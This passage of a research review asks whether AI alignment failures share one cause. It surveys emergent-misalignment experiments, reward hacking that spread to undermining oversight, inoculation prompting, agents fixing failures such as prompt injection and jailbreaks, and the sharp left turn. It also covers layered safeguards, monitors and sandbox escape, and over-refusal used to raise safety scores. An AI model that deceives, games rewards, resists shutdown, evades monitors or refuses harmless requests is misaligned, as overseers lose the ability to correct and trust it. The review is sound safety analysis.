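They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after the bad training, then turned each one up to see what the model did. Ten stood out because turning any one of them up made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made misaligned models behave better. The strongest, called the "toxic persona" feature, becomes active in ordinary text when morally questionable characters speak. Its activity perfectly separated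 the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the kinds of training they examined.

They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it first trains on. The model can easily get better at writing bad car advice by becoming more like a character who would give it, and such a character would misbehave in other ways too. If so, one change inside the model causes many failures.

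The effect of corrective training generalized as well. Training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code, and training on the same number of examples of correct health advice reduced misaligned answers to only 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so training on an unrelated subject removed the general misalignment more easily than the original coding fault.

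The ten features also had different effects. Turning up the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention wanting control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Several related features therefore seem to be involved, and the failures they cause only partly overlap.

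### Blocking the cause in advance

Similar features exist in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models whose weights anyone can download. By turning up single features, they made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They could also return misaligned models to near-normal behaviour. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

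Nadaf ran a stricter test by identifying the suspected cause before any bad training. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same answer twice, once after an introduction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the answer was identical, the difference in the model's activity reflected the change in the described speaker. The differences from four unrelated fields overlapped 657 times as much as random patterns would.

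Nadaf then blocked the shared pattern throughout training on bad advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking a random pattern of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the shared pattern to a model with no bad training produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is close to the ideal experiment for a shared cause, because blocking the pattern prevented the failures and adding it produced them.

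Timing made a large difference. Blocking the pattern after the bad training had finished removed only about a third of the misalignment, and directly editing the trained model's weights did not remove the tendency. Nadaf also cites an experiment on a smaller model in which Drake and Eberstadt steered away from the persona during training, and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. So researchers may know what failures have in common and still not know how to fix them.

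Blocking the pattern during training also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice on the topic it was trained on, so blocking it didn't separate the narrow fault from the broad one. Nadaf points out that both measurements use the same alignment score, so anything that raises the score everywhere will seem to remove both faults. Unlike in the original finding, the model's answers were no more misaligned after training on insecure code than after training on the same code for educational use.

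Even when failures spread, they spread unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow training shifts a model's internal activity in similar directions for the training questions and for unrelated ones, but that the amount of misalignment varies across questions. In Nadaf's experiment, the misaligned model gave bad answers to some questions nearly half the time and never to others.

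### When cheating on code spreads

The training in those experiments was deliberately bad, but reward hacking can arise by accident. In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models that had learned to exploit coding rewards also cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to undermine human oversight, although nobody had trained them to do these other things.

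In an independent replication, *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave the open model Llama-3.3-70B 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that passing them usually meant cheating. They told the model about the available cheats and rewarded it for passing. As cheating rose to nearly 100%, the average of ten other measures of misbehaviour also rose. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, so the extra training alone is unlikely to have caused the increase.

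Failures may spread less widely in more realistic conditions. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to exploit rewards on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more prone to invent facts, but it scored 0% on their main test of broad misalignment. The toxic persona feature still became more active. Its activity may have risen too little to affect the model's answers, or only some failures may spread through it.

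### Keeping the fault and stopping the spread

One way to prevent the spread is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers add an instruction permitting the bad behaviour to the training prompt, then remove it when they use the model. Jose and Stastny told their model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. It cheated as much as before, but its scores for other misbehaviour were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

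This is strong evidence that the faults can occur separately, because one is almost universal while the others stay near normal. It also fits the persona explanation. A model that cheats because the instructions allow it doesn't resemble a dishonest character the way one that cheats without permission does, so training is less likely to strengthen that character.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) offers a related explanation. If the prompt already leads the model to show a trait, training puts less pressure on the model to adopt the trait generally. But inoculation isn't always precise. When researchers inoculated a model against learning to write in Spanish, the inoculation also changed how strongly the model learned to write in capital letters, for reasons they could not explain. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in another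 replication of the cheating result.

Jose and Stastny then tried to achieve the same result by changing the model's beliefs in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents describing reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to approve of reward hacking and defended this view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring worse on all ten measures.

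The documents may have strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad behaviour. In a separate experiment, the same method created a new association. Models were first trained on documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical opinions, and those that then learned to cheat also adopted the opinions. This suggests that failures sometimes occur together because of the text a model was trained on, and that a model trained on different text might show different combinations of failures.

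Training on documents has worked better elsewhere. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers prepared models with inoculating material before training them on risky advice. In one version, the rate of risky advice fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and the rate of broader misalignment fell from 0.41 to 0.17, both drops of a little under 60%. Preparation that dealt with misuse or rogue behaviour also reduced risky advice, although the material didn't focus on it, so in this case one intervention clearly transferred to other failures.

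However, a fix that seems to stop misalignment from spreading may only restrict where it appears. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and good conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when the researchers asked the model to format its answers like the code, 25.0% were misaligned.

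They found the same pattern after other fixes. Models that learned to write insecure code and then trained on 10,000 good conversations looked aligned on standard tests, but still misbehaved when a question contained cues related to code. This is a reason to doubt that the 120 examples in the OpenAI experiment removed the problem completely. Models trained with inoculation also behaved well until a prompt resembled the one from training, and even an instruction with the opposite meaning could set off the bad behaviour. The effect was weaker when models trained on their own outputs or on written reasoning, but it did not disappear.

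Inoculation may therefore separate a narrow fault from broad misalignment in ordinary conversations but leave them connected in situations that resemble training. To find out, researchers would have to repeat every test with cues from the training material, and they might not know which cues matter.

### Ten failures and ten cures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, took a different approach by trying to cure failures one at a time. They used AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to invent and test training methods against ten failures:

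- sycophancy
- jailbreaks (harmful requests wrapped in tricks that get past a model's refusals)
- prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model is processing)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

Each method had about half an hour to train a small model. The agents improved on all ten failures, and for each one their best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

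In these experiments the researchers measured only the failure the agents were trying to cure, along with a few general skills, and they used different models for different failures. The results therefore don't show whether the cure for sycophancy made deception rarer, more common or neither, so ten successful cures aren't enough to show that there are ten separable problems. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a method could cause a new failure without affecting the score. The cures may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores for that skill fell in all ten cases, though each fall was within the margin of error.

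The study provides better evidence that a fix for one test may not carry over to other tests of the same failure. When a team of agents worked on a single test of prompt injection, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On two other prompt-injection tests, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap and −11.9%, meaning it made the model worse on the second. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak test also made almost no difference, on average, to the tests they hadn't worked on.

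These methods failed to transfer partly because the agents were trying to raise one score, so they had no reason to prefer a method that worked more widely. When they had to improve several tests together, their methods did generalise to the unseen one. But the researchers had chosen unseen tests in which the failure arose in the same way as in the others. They distinguish lying under pressure from lying on instruction, and note that fixing one need not fix the other. "Deception" may therefore cover several problems.

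In two further experiments, the agents spent a week trying to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once in much larger models. The list was somewhat different and included self-harm and child safety. All ten improved in 116 of 340 attempts on a 32-billion-parameter model and in 141 of 227 on a 72-billion-parameter model. The behaviour that most often got worse was helping with harmful projects. The models became more willing to do this in 135 attempts on the smaller model and 51 on the larger one, but the change was almost never statistically significant.

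These results show that the ten improvements are compatible, but not that the failures share a cause. The agents were looking for methods that improved all ten, and a method could do that by addressing several unrelated causes.

The agents also found that they could reduce many failures by making the model refuse more requests. On the smaller model, the attempt with the highest safety score got 48.02, compared with 21.61 for the best attempt that the researchers accepted. It did better on nine of the ten behaviours, but it also refused more harmless requests. Refusal can reduce several problems that have different sources, so a study that found all ten failures falling together would be misleading unless it also checked whether refusals had increased.

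In a final experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 together, because they thought fixing one might worsen another. The best method used about 2,400 training examples, and the resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the released version. The method could have worked with so little data even if the failures had nothing in common, since 2,400 examples is 240 for each failure, and Wang and colleagues had reversed most of one model's misalignment with 120.

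A direct test would be to take one model, fix each of the ten failures separately, and measure all ten after each fix. That would give 90 measurements of how fixing one failure affects another. If the failures shared a cause, most of the 90 should show improvement, and more than the same amount of harmless training would produce.

### Are some models worse at everything?

The choice of models in the ten-failure study provides a little evidence about whether models that do badly on one test also do badly on others. For each failure, the researchers excluded models that scored too high or too low, then chose the one with the most room to improve. They ended up with five models, including one for deception, another for jailbreaks and privacy, and a third for social bias and concealing uncertainty. If a single quality determined how aligned a model was, one model should have come last more consistently.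 The evidence is weak because of the exclusions, and because small differences in score could have decided which model they chose.

A strong correlation would also be hard to interpret. Suppose one developer works hard on both honesty and bias, and another neglects both. The first developer's models will do better on tests of both even if the two problems are unrelated, so the correlation would reflect the developers' effort. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing versions of one model that differ in a single stage of training.

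### Is this the cause Soares describes?

The best evidence for a shared cause of failures in current models concerns a kind of character that a model can imitate. It comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which the effects of a small amount of bad training spread surprisingly far. The models in these experiments did not become more capable, whereas Soares describes a failure caused by a leap in capability.

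The two explanations also predict different failures. A sharp left turn should break the good habits that obstruct an AI's aims and spare those that help. In the OpenMind story, accepting shutdown is a habit of the first kind and avoiding wishful thinking is one of the second. An AI with a bad character can also fail in ways that don't serve its aims. Dubiński and colleagues note that Betley's misaligned models did worse on a test of truthfulness, and Wang's models recommended foolish schemes as well as cruel ones.

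| | Imitating a bad character | Sharp left turn |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | Training that rewards bad behaviour | Skill spreading far beyond training |
| What fails | Many kinds of good behaviour, including accuracy | Restraints that obstruct the AI's aims |
| What a little good training does | Reverses much of it, at least on standard tests | Would probably not survive the turn |

Emergent misalignment is therefore weak evidence for Soares's core difficulty. It could even be mildly encouraging, since it suggests that models group many kinds of good behaviour together, and training one may strengthen others. But the same grouping means that a small amount of bad training can damage many kinds of behaviour at once.

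To explain why good results from present models don't reassure him, Soares points out that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this doesn't make it more likely that chimpanzees with greatly enhanced intelligence would give up their hunger drives once they understood genetic fitness. An animal's response to training now may be little evidence of what it would want if it were much smarter.

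Soares anticipates the objection that his view can't be tested. He names in advance some results that he wouldn't count against it, such as a language model answering moral questions as well as it answers others. He does this partly so that he can refer back to them when people later ask him to change his mind, and he says he isn't promising to ignore evidence. A full superintelligence that arrived without a sharp left turn would obviously convince him that he was wrong, but he notes that this would come too late to be useful.

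His view can be testable in principle and still be hard to test with current models. Suppose someone gives the sharp left turn a 50% chance of happening. They think there is a 95% chance that results on alignment tests would improve beforehand if it is coming, and a 99% chance if it isn't. After seeing the improvement, they should lower their estimate only to about 49%. In this invented example, the evidence counts against the view but barely changes its probability. Likewise, pessimists can use bad behaviour in current models as support only to the extent that they expected it more strongly than optimists did.

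Christiano complains that Yudkowsky has made too few predictions to be judged by. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he writes that if Yudkowsky had made concrete predictions about AI over the previous ten years, people more like Christiano would probably have beaten him on many of them. Christiano can't tell whether the success of language models that imitate human thought should count against Yudkowsky, though he suspects it should, and he asks Yudkowsky for predictions about the future. He also considers two of Yudkowsky's forecasts about how science works wrong or mistaken in approach: that physicists would be wrong about the Higgs boson, and that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry.

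Those forecasts have little to do with whether alignment failures share a cause, so they are better evidence about Yudkowsky's confidence than about his list. Evidence could also count against Christiano's view. If developers successfully aligned several generations of models and the same methods then failed after a small gain in ability, his hope that gradual training would be enough would look much weaker.

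Both sides could bet on a test that compares versions of one model as it gains skill in fields outside its training. Researchers would give it the same training in accepting shutdown and in avoiding wishful thinking, then see how well each lesson lasted. If both lasted equally well, that would count somewhat against Soares. If wishful thinking stayed rare while resistance to shutdown increased, that would support his mechanism much more directly than the finding that a model trained to give bad car advice started recommending bank robbery. Soares could still reply that the model was not yet capable enough, unless he had named a capability threshold in advance.

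## Does the answer change what researchers should work on?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that surviving AGI requires people to solve ten problems and that they have an 80% chance of solving each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of solving all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If the problems share one cause, so that people solve either all of them or none, the chance is 80%. Someone who thinks these two cases are equally likely should put the chance of success at about 45%.

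One core difficulty is therefore not bad news in itself, since in this example it makes success seven times as likely as ten independent problems would. The odds would be equal only if the core difficulty had about a 10% chance of being solved.

The answer matters more for the value of a particular project. If there are ten independent problems, each with an 80% chance of being solved, raising that chance to 90% for one of them raises the chance of solving all ten from about 11% to 12%, so a project helps a little whichever problem it addresses. Doing the same for all ten raises the overall chance to about 35%. If there is a single core difficulty with a 10% chance of being solved, one project that addresses it directly might double that chance, while many projects that deal only with its effects might not change it at all. A researcher choosing a project therefore needs to know how hard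 the core difficulty is and whether work on the individual problems would help solve it.

The effect reverses when any one success would be enough, as with Christiano's several hopes for alignment. A shared cause of failure then lowers the odds that at least one succeeds.

### Soares's review of research plans

In July 2022, Soares reviewed more than a dozen research proposals and asked whether each would help with the generalisation problem if it succeeded by its own standards.

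Soares wrote most of the review as dialogues with imaginary versions of other researchers. He warned that these were not the same as the real people, that he had probably misunderstood some proposals in important ways, and that he had shown only a few of the dialogues to those researchers. The review is therefore better evidence of his views than of flaws in the proposals.

He thinks truthfulness training misses the difficulty. It would help only if truthfulness were more likely than other good traits to survive the sharp left turn, and he had not heard a reason to expect that. His objection to ELK is similar. He considers a plan to train a second system to report what the AI knows, and a third to use those reports to expose bad behaviour so that training can remove it. But if the AI's new abilities came from somewhere other than training, more training might not correct the AI quickly enough.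 He thinks the plan avoids this problem only by assuming that slow training produces most of the AI's gains in ability.

Drexler's siloed AI services would have to end the dangerous period before anyone built a more general AI. Soares expects the general systems to arrive first and end the world, but he is still glad that some people are looking for ways around the problem.

One section of the review uses real quotations, from Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who want AIs to detect when their training data support more than one goal. For example, an image classifier meant to recognise collapsed lungs might instead learn to recognise the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. In their small benchmark, a model trains on pictures of faces in which the expression always matches a word written on the picture. The model is then shown a smiling face with "SAD" written on it, and should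 detect that its training labels could have referred to either the face or the word. The same kind of ambiguity led the CoinRun agent to run past the coin.

Soares thinks getting an AI to ask about ambiguous cases is worth doing but shallow, because it doesn't explain how to make a powerful AI pursue the answer. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the review, says making a classifier cautious relates to making AGI safe as building a safe bridge relates to building a safe lift. Armstrong replied that asking people was a minor part of the method. He said the main part was getting the AI to generate several ways of extending its goal to new situations, including at least one that humans would survive, and then choosing well among them.

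Soares gives more credit to John Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, the idea that the world largely determines which concepts are useful. He says the first step towards directing an AI is identifying its concepts in a way that still works when the AI's way of thinking changes.

He also credits ambitious interpretability, which means understanding a network well enough to redirect it. He considers this slightly more likely to succeed than natural abstractions, though he thinks both are very unlikely, and he says most interpretability researchers aim much lower. In a comment, Wentworth lists what more ambitious tools would have to do:

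- keep working when developers change an AI's design or when its own concepts change
- reliably connect structures inside the AI to things that people understand
- guarantee that no important or dangerous thinking bypasses those structures.

Wentworth adds that understanding each of 100 parts doesn't mean understanding the system they form. If it did, we would already understand neural networks, because a single artificial neuron is very simple. So believing in one core difficulty can affect a researcher's choices even within one field. Someone who wants to catch failures in this year's model can look for features specific to that model, while someone worried about the sharp left turn needs tools that will still work after it happens.

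Soares counts at least nine approaches that assume the central problem away or try to avoid it, and about two that might make AI a little safer if someone else solved it. One or two others could help with the central problem if they succeeded far beyond his expectations, and about three that MIRI supports address part of it. He was slightly surprised to find so many relevant approaches, but most researchers were working on the others. He predicts "death by problem not assailed" rather than death from a problem that is too hard.

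Believing that alignment has a single core problem is a reason to want many different attempts at it rather than putting everyone on one project. Soares would be more hopeful if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely uncorrelated agendas, even if he doubted each one as much as he doubts natural abstractions. If each agenda had an independent 1% chance of solving the core problem, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 3% with three agendas and about 63% with a hundred. The gain would be much smaller if all hundred relied on the same doubtful premise.

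### What the researchers replied

Rohin Shah agreed that the plans he considers do little about a sharp left turn. He thinks such a turn is unlikely and is trying to solve alignment in the situations he expects. His plan is to strengthen human oversight as much as possible, so that it detects problems in both what an AI does and how it reasons. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%, but agreed that more people should work directly on the possibility that the problem is hard.

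Both replies are mainly about how likely Soares's problem is, and neither shows that a different set of projects would solve it. If Ngo's 20% estimate is right, ignoring the problem would be reckless, but the whole field shouldn't work on it.

Soares discusses a paper on AI truthfulness whose alignment appendix says that research on making AI truthful will meet many of the same difficulties as alignment research. The appendix's main author replied that truthfulness was never meant to be a plan for the central problem. The author hoped that truthfulness research would lead people who would not otherwise study alignment to work on useful parts of it, such as interpretability. On this view, the similarity between the problems is a reason to start with whichever one attracts more people.

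Paul Christiano's reply is the fullest defence of working on particular difficulties. He would find the hardest concrete difficulties that people understand, try to solve them, and expect to discover more along the way. He complained that Soares had not described the expected leap in capability precisely enough for anyone to check whether an alignment method would survive it. So he listed four ways in which an AI might gain abilities that its developers' training procedure did not directly produce:

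- It might search for good plans or hypotheses inside its own network.
- Some of its patterns of thought might spread at the expense of others simply because they are good at gaining influence.
- It might work out how to think better.
- It might adopt new algorithms that bring alignment problems of their own.

He thinks some of these are real problems, but that none clearly defeats his approach. In the first case, training would have to teach the AI to align its own internal search. This would be difficult if a search that served people's goals was much harder to learn than one that didn't. Researchers can already study that difficulty using ordinary training methods.

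Wentworth objected that describing the problem clearly might be the hard part. If so, researchers who work on the parts people can already describe might reach the rest very slowly or never. He added that Christiano's method would ignore dangers nobody had thought of, which is the opposite of how security experts should think. Christiano answered that "concrete" did not have to mean "formal". He wanted examples of how an approach fails, and he thought existing approaches failed for ordinary reasons that people could already explain without mentioning a sharp left turn.

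Christiano answered the point about security with a caricature of Wentworth's objection that he admitted was unfair. In it, a cryptographer is trying to stop an attacker from secretly intercepting messages between two people, and a sceptic objects that the real difficulty is that security is hard, and that fixing this attack ignores all the unknown ones. Christiano thinks people with good security habits spend most of their time on specific risks. If several risks share a deeper pattern, he thinks it should be possible to point to that pattern in a particular case. Wentworth wrote that he basically accepted this reply. Elsewhere in the discussion, though, he argued that when many strategies seem to fail in a similar way, researchers should treat the similarity as evidence even before they can formalise it.

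Christiano's argument reduces the need to choose between working on the core and working on individual problems. If a core exists and produces recognisable failures, researchers can learn about it by studying one of those failures closely. His method would do badly only if the core appeared in none of the cases anyone could describe, or if researchers treated each fix as a success and never asked why the next failure resembled earlier ones.

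### Feedback and partial progress

If the problems are separable, researchers can divide the work. A security engineer doesn't need to know how goals form in a neural network to improve the sealed environment a model runs in. Some fixes are also useful immediately, because a model that deceives its users does harm even if it can't threaten humanity.

The best argument for working item by item is that researchers can see whether they are succeeding. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on difficult tasks for a long time. When some staff started using it, it failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, made new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and began to monitor whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. It reports that better results on the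 new tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

But OpenAI could learn from these failures because people noticed them and nothing irreversible had happened. If a model hid its intentions until it could escape, developers would not have the same chance to learn. The new tests also came from failures that had already happened, so they are weaker evidence about kinds of failure that only a more capable model would show.

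Feedback can also make a research programme look better than it is. Soares compares the field to people who respond to the danger of a pandemic by encouraging everyone to eat healthily. They could measure real improvements in diet and still be unprepared for the virus. One commenter on his review thinks alignment made very little progress in the preceding years despite an influx of talent, money and prestige, and worries that experts' salaries and standing depend on believing their work is useful. Misleading feedback is a particular problem for separate projects, because each can meet its own targets while nobody checks whether the targets matter.

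A mix of research would guard against both errors. Some people would fix failures that models already show, and others would study problems that might connect those failures. The second group should say in advance what result would make them give up. The right proportions depend on probabilities that researchers dispute. Soares concluded in 2022 that far too few people were working on the core difficulty, but that conclusion doesn't require everyone to change projects.

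### Layers of safeguards

AI developers now mostly use several safeguards together. One way to organise them is a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases. OpenAI calls that goal an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because more capable AIs behave in complex new ways.

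As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains, the proposal has three main technical parts:

- *Alignment training*: Developers should check training data, avoid rewarding models that cheat, and track whether models recognise tests. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its thoughts from monitors.
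- *Containment*: Developers should have partly trained versions of their strongest models attack the sandboxes that hold them, then fix any weaknesses.
- *Monitoring*: A live system should look for bad actions, alert a person and automatically pause a run before it causes harm.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

OpenAI was already using similar safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system that checks a model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text. It passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The system adds about 20% to the computing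 power needed to run the models it monitors.

The balance between the layers changes as a model moves into use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company depends more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure that a model is aligned, and that alignment and controls on the wider system matter more once the model has broader access. OpenAI concluded from its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 that it should not rely on sandboxes alone.

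Layering safeguards is very effective if they fail independently. Suppose a dangerous action can do harm only if alignment training, monitoring and containment all fail to stop it, and each fails 10% of the time. One dangerous action in a thousand gets through if the failures are independent, compared with one in ten if they always happen together. Even rare shared failures matter a lot. If 1% of dangerous actions come from an AI that can defeat all three safeguards, and the failures are otherwise independent, the share that gets through rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

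Soares's account of the sharp left turn describes how a single leap in capability could make several safeguards fail together. The leap could undo the good behavior that training had produced, help the AI hide its reasoning from the monitor, and let it find a flaw in the sandbox. OpenAI tries to reduce this risk by having teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape, but passing this test shows only that the sandbox can hold OpenAI's current models.

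Layered safeguards can still be useful if there is one core difficulty. While containment works, a failure is survivable, and developers can study it and try again. The safeguards provide some of the retries that people will lack according to item 3, even if they don't address why capabilities generalise further than alignment. How long developers can keep retrying depends on how quickly AIs become able to defeat the safeguards.

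The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a huge improvement if the company fully carried them out. But he doubts that doing everything in them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and he worries about relying on lists of risks. You can't tell from a list whether it is complete. Someone who finds a missing risk can add it if the risks are separate, but if they have a common cause, developers could deal with every effect on the list and leave the cause in place.

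thezvi also wants OpenAI to count an intended or attempted violation as a misalignment incident, even if a safeguard prevents it. This would help researchers study the connection between failures. If they recorded only escapes, an improved sandbox would make the AI look better aligned when its motives had not changed.

### Giving the research to AIs

Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. AI agents can already do some alignment research. For example, they have developed training methods to counter ten measured failures. If most of the remaining problems are separate and easy to score, AIs could work on many of them in parallel while people check the results on tests the AIs haven't seen.

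A core difficulty would be harder to delegate to AI than separable problems. Part of the work would be to find the right question, and an impressive answer to the wrong one could still score well. AI labour would then produce small fixes much faster than insight. Yudkowsky's more basic objection is that an AI able to do alignment research better than people would already be dangerous.

Christiano's reply to Soares supports a more hopeful view of delegating alignment work to AI. He argues that if people have succeeded at alignment so far, their AI will see new alignment difficulties as a problem and try to solve them, so people should treat it somewhat like a future generation of human researchers and give it a good start. He accepts that AI will make new problems arrive faster, but expects it to produce solutions faster too.

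This means each generation of AI has to pass alignment on to the next. If each handover has a 95% chance of success, the chance that ten in a row succeed is about 60%. At 99%, it is about 90%. The odds for each handover might improve if the AIs became better at alignment research, but a hidden fault in an early generation could also affect the judgment of every later one. In Soares's view, the handover across the sharp left turn is much less likely to succeed than the ones before it, so earlier successes are weak evidence that it will work.

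Soares argued that an alliance of AGI developers would need leaders who could tell good plans from bad ones. A company with thousands of alignment papers written by AIs would need the same ability. Christiano's claim that research is easier to check than to produce is therefore important whether there is one core problem or many, but checking would be harder if there were a core problem and people didn't yet know what a solution looked like.

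Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI itself as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AIs develop better AIs without people, until it is safe. OpenAI also warned that people might struggle to monitor or direct AI development as AIs did more of the research. People might have the same trouble with alignment research, because the AIs would be producing the evidence that people used to decide whether to trust them.

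### Why MIRI turned to a halt

In his 2022 review, Soares had little hope for political solutions. He thought the chance to stop AGI developers from racing had passed in about 2015 and that effective global coordination was unachievable, although he said sufficiently good coordination would be enough to win. Even an alliance would have to use its time well, because the cost of building an unaligned AGI would keep falling.

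In January 2024, MIRI said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and moved policy and public communication ahead of its own technical research. It now wants governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for a wider audience.

The change fits the view that alignment has a hard but solvable core. In 2022 Soares guessed that research in the directions he most respected would take a century, at the previous decade's pace, to explain minds well enough to align them. He thought fifty researchers might do much better than the three to six then working in those directions. A halt would provide time to recruit those people and let them work, though it would not itself solve the technical problem. It would also allow more time to enhance human intelligence,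 which Soares supported in 2022 but doubted could happen soon enough.

But the case for a halt doesn't depend on there being a single core difficulty. Ten separate problems could also take too long to solve while rival companies raced to build AGI, and solving any of the proposed technical cores wouldn't end that race. MIRI's change of strategy therefore mainly reflects its belief that people need more time than they have.

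Belief in a core makes more difference to when development should resume. In August 2026, Help Net Security reported that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks while it improved its research environments and monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. This approach makes sense if developers can fix known weaknesses and check the results. Someone who shares Soares's view would welcome the pause but would not think stronger sandboxes and better test scores were enough to end it. They would also ask whether anyone had learned how to keep an AI's goals in place when its abilities grew far beyond its training.
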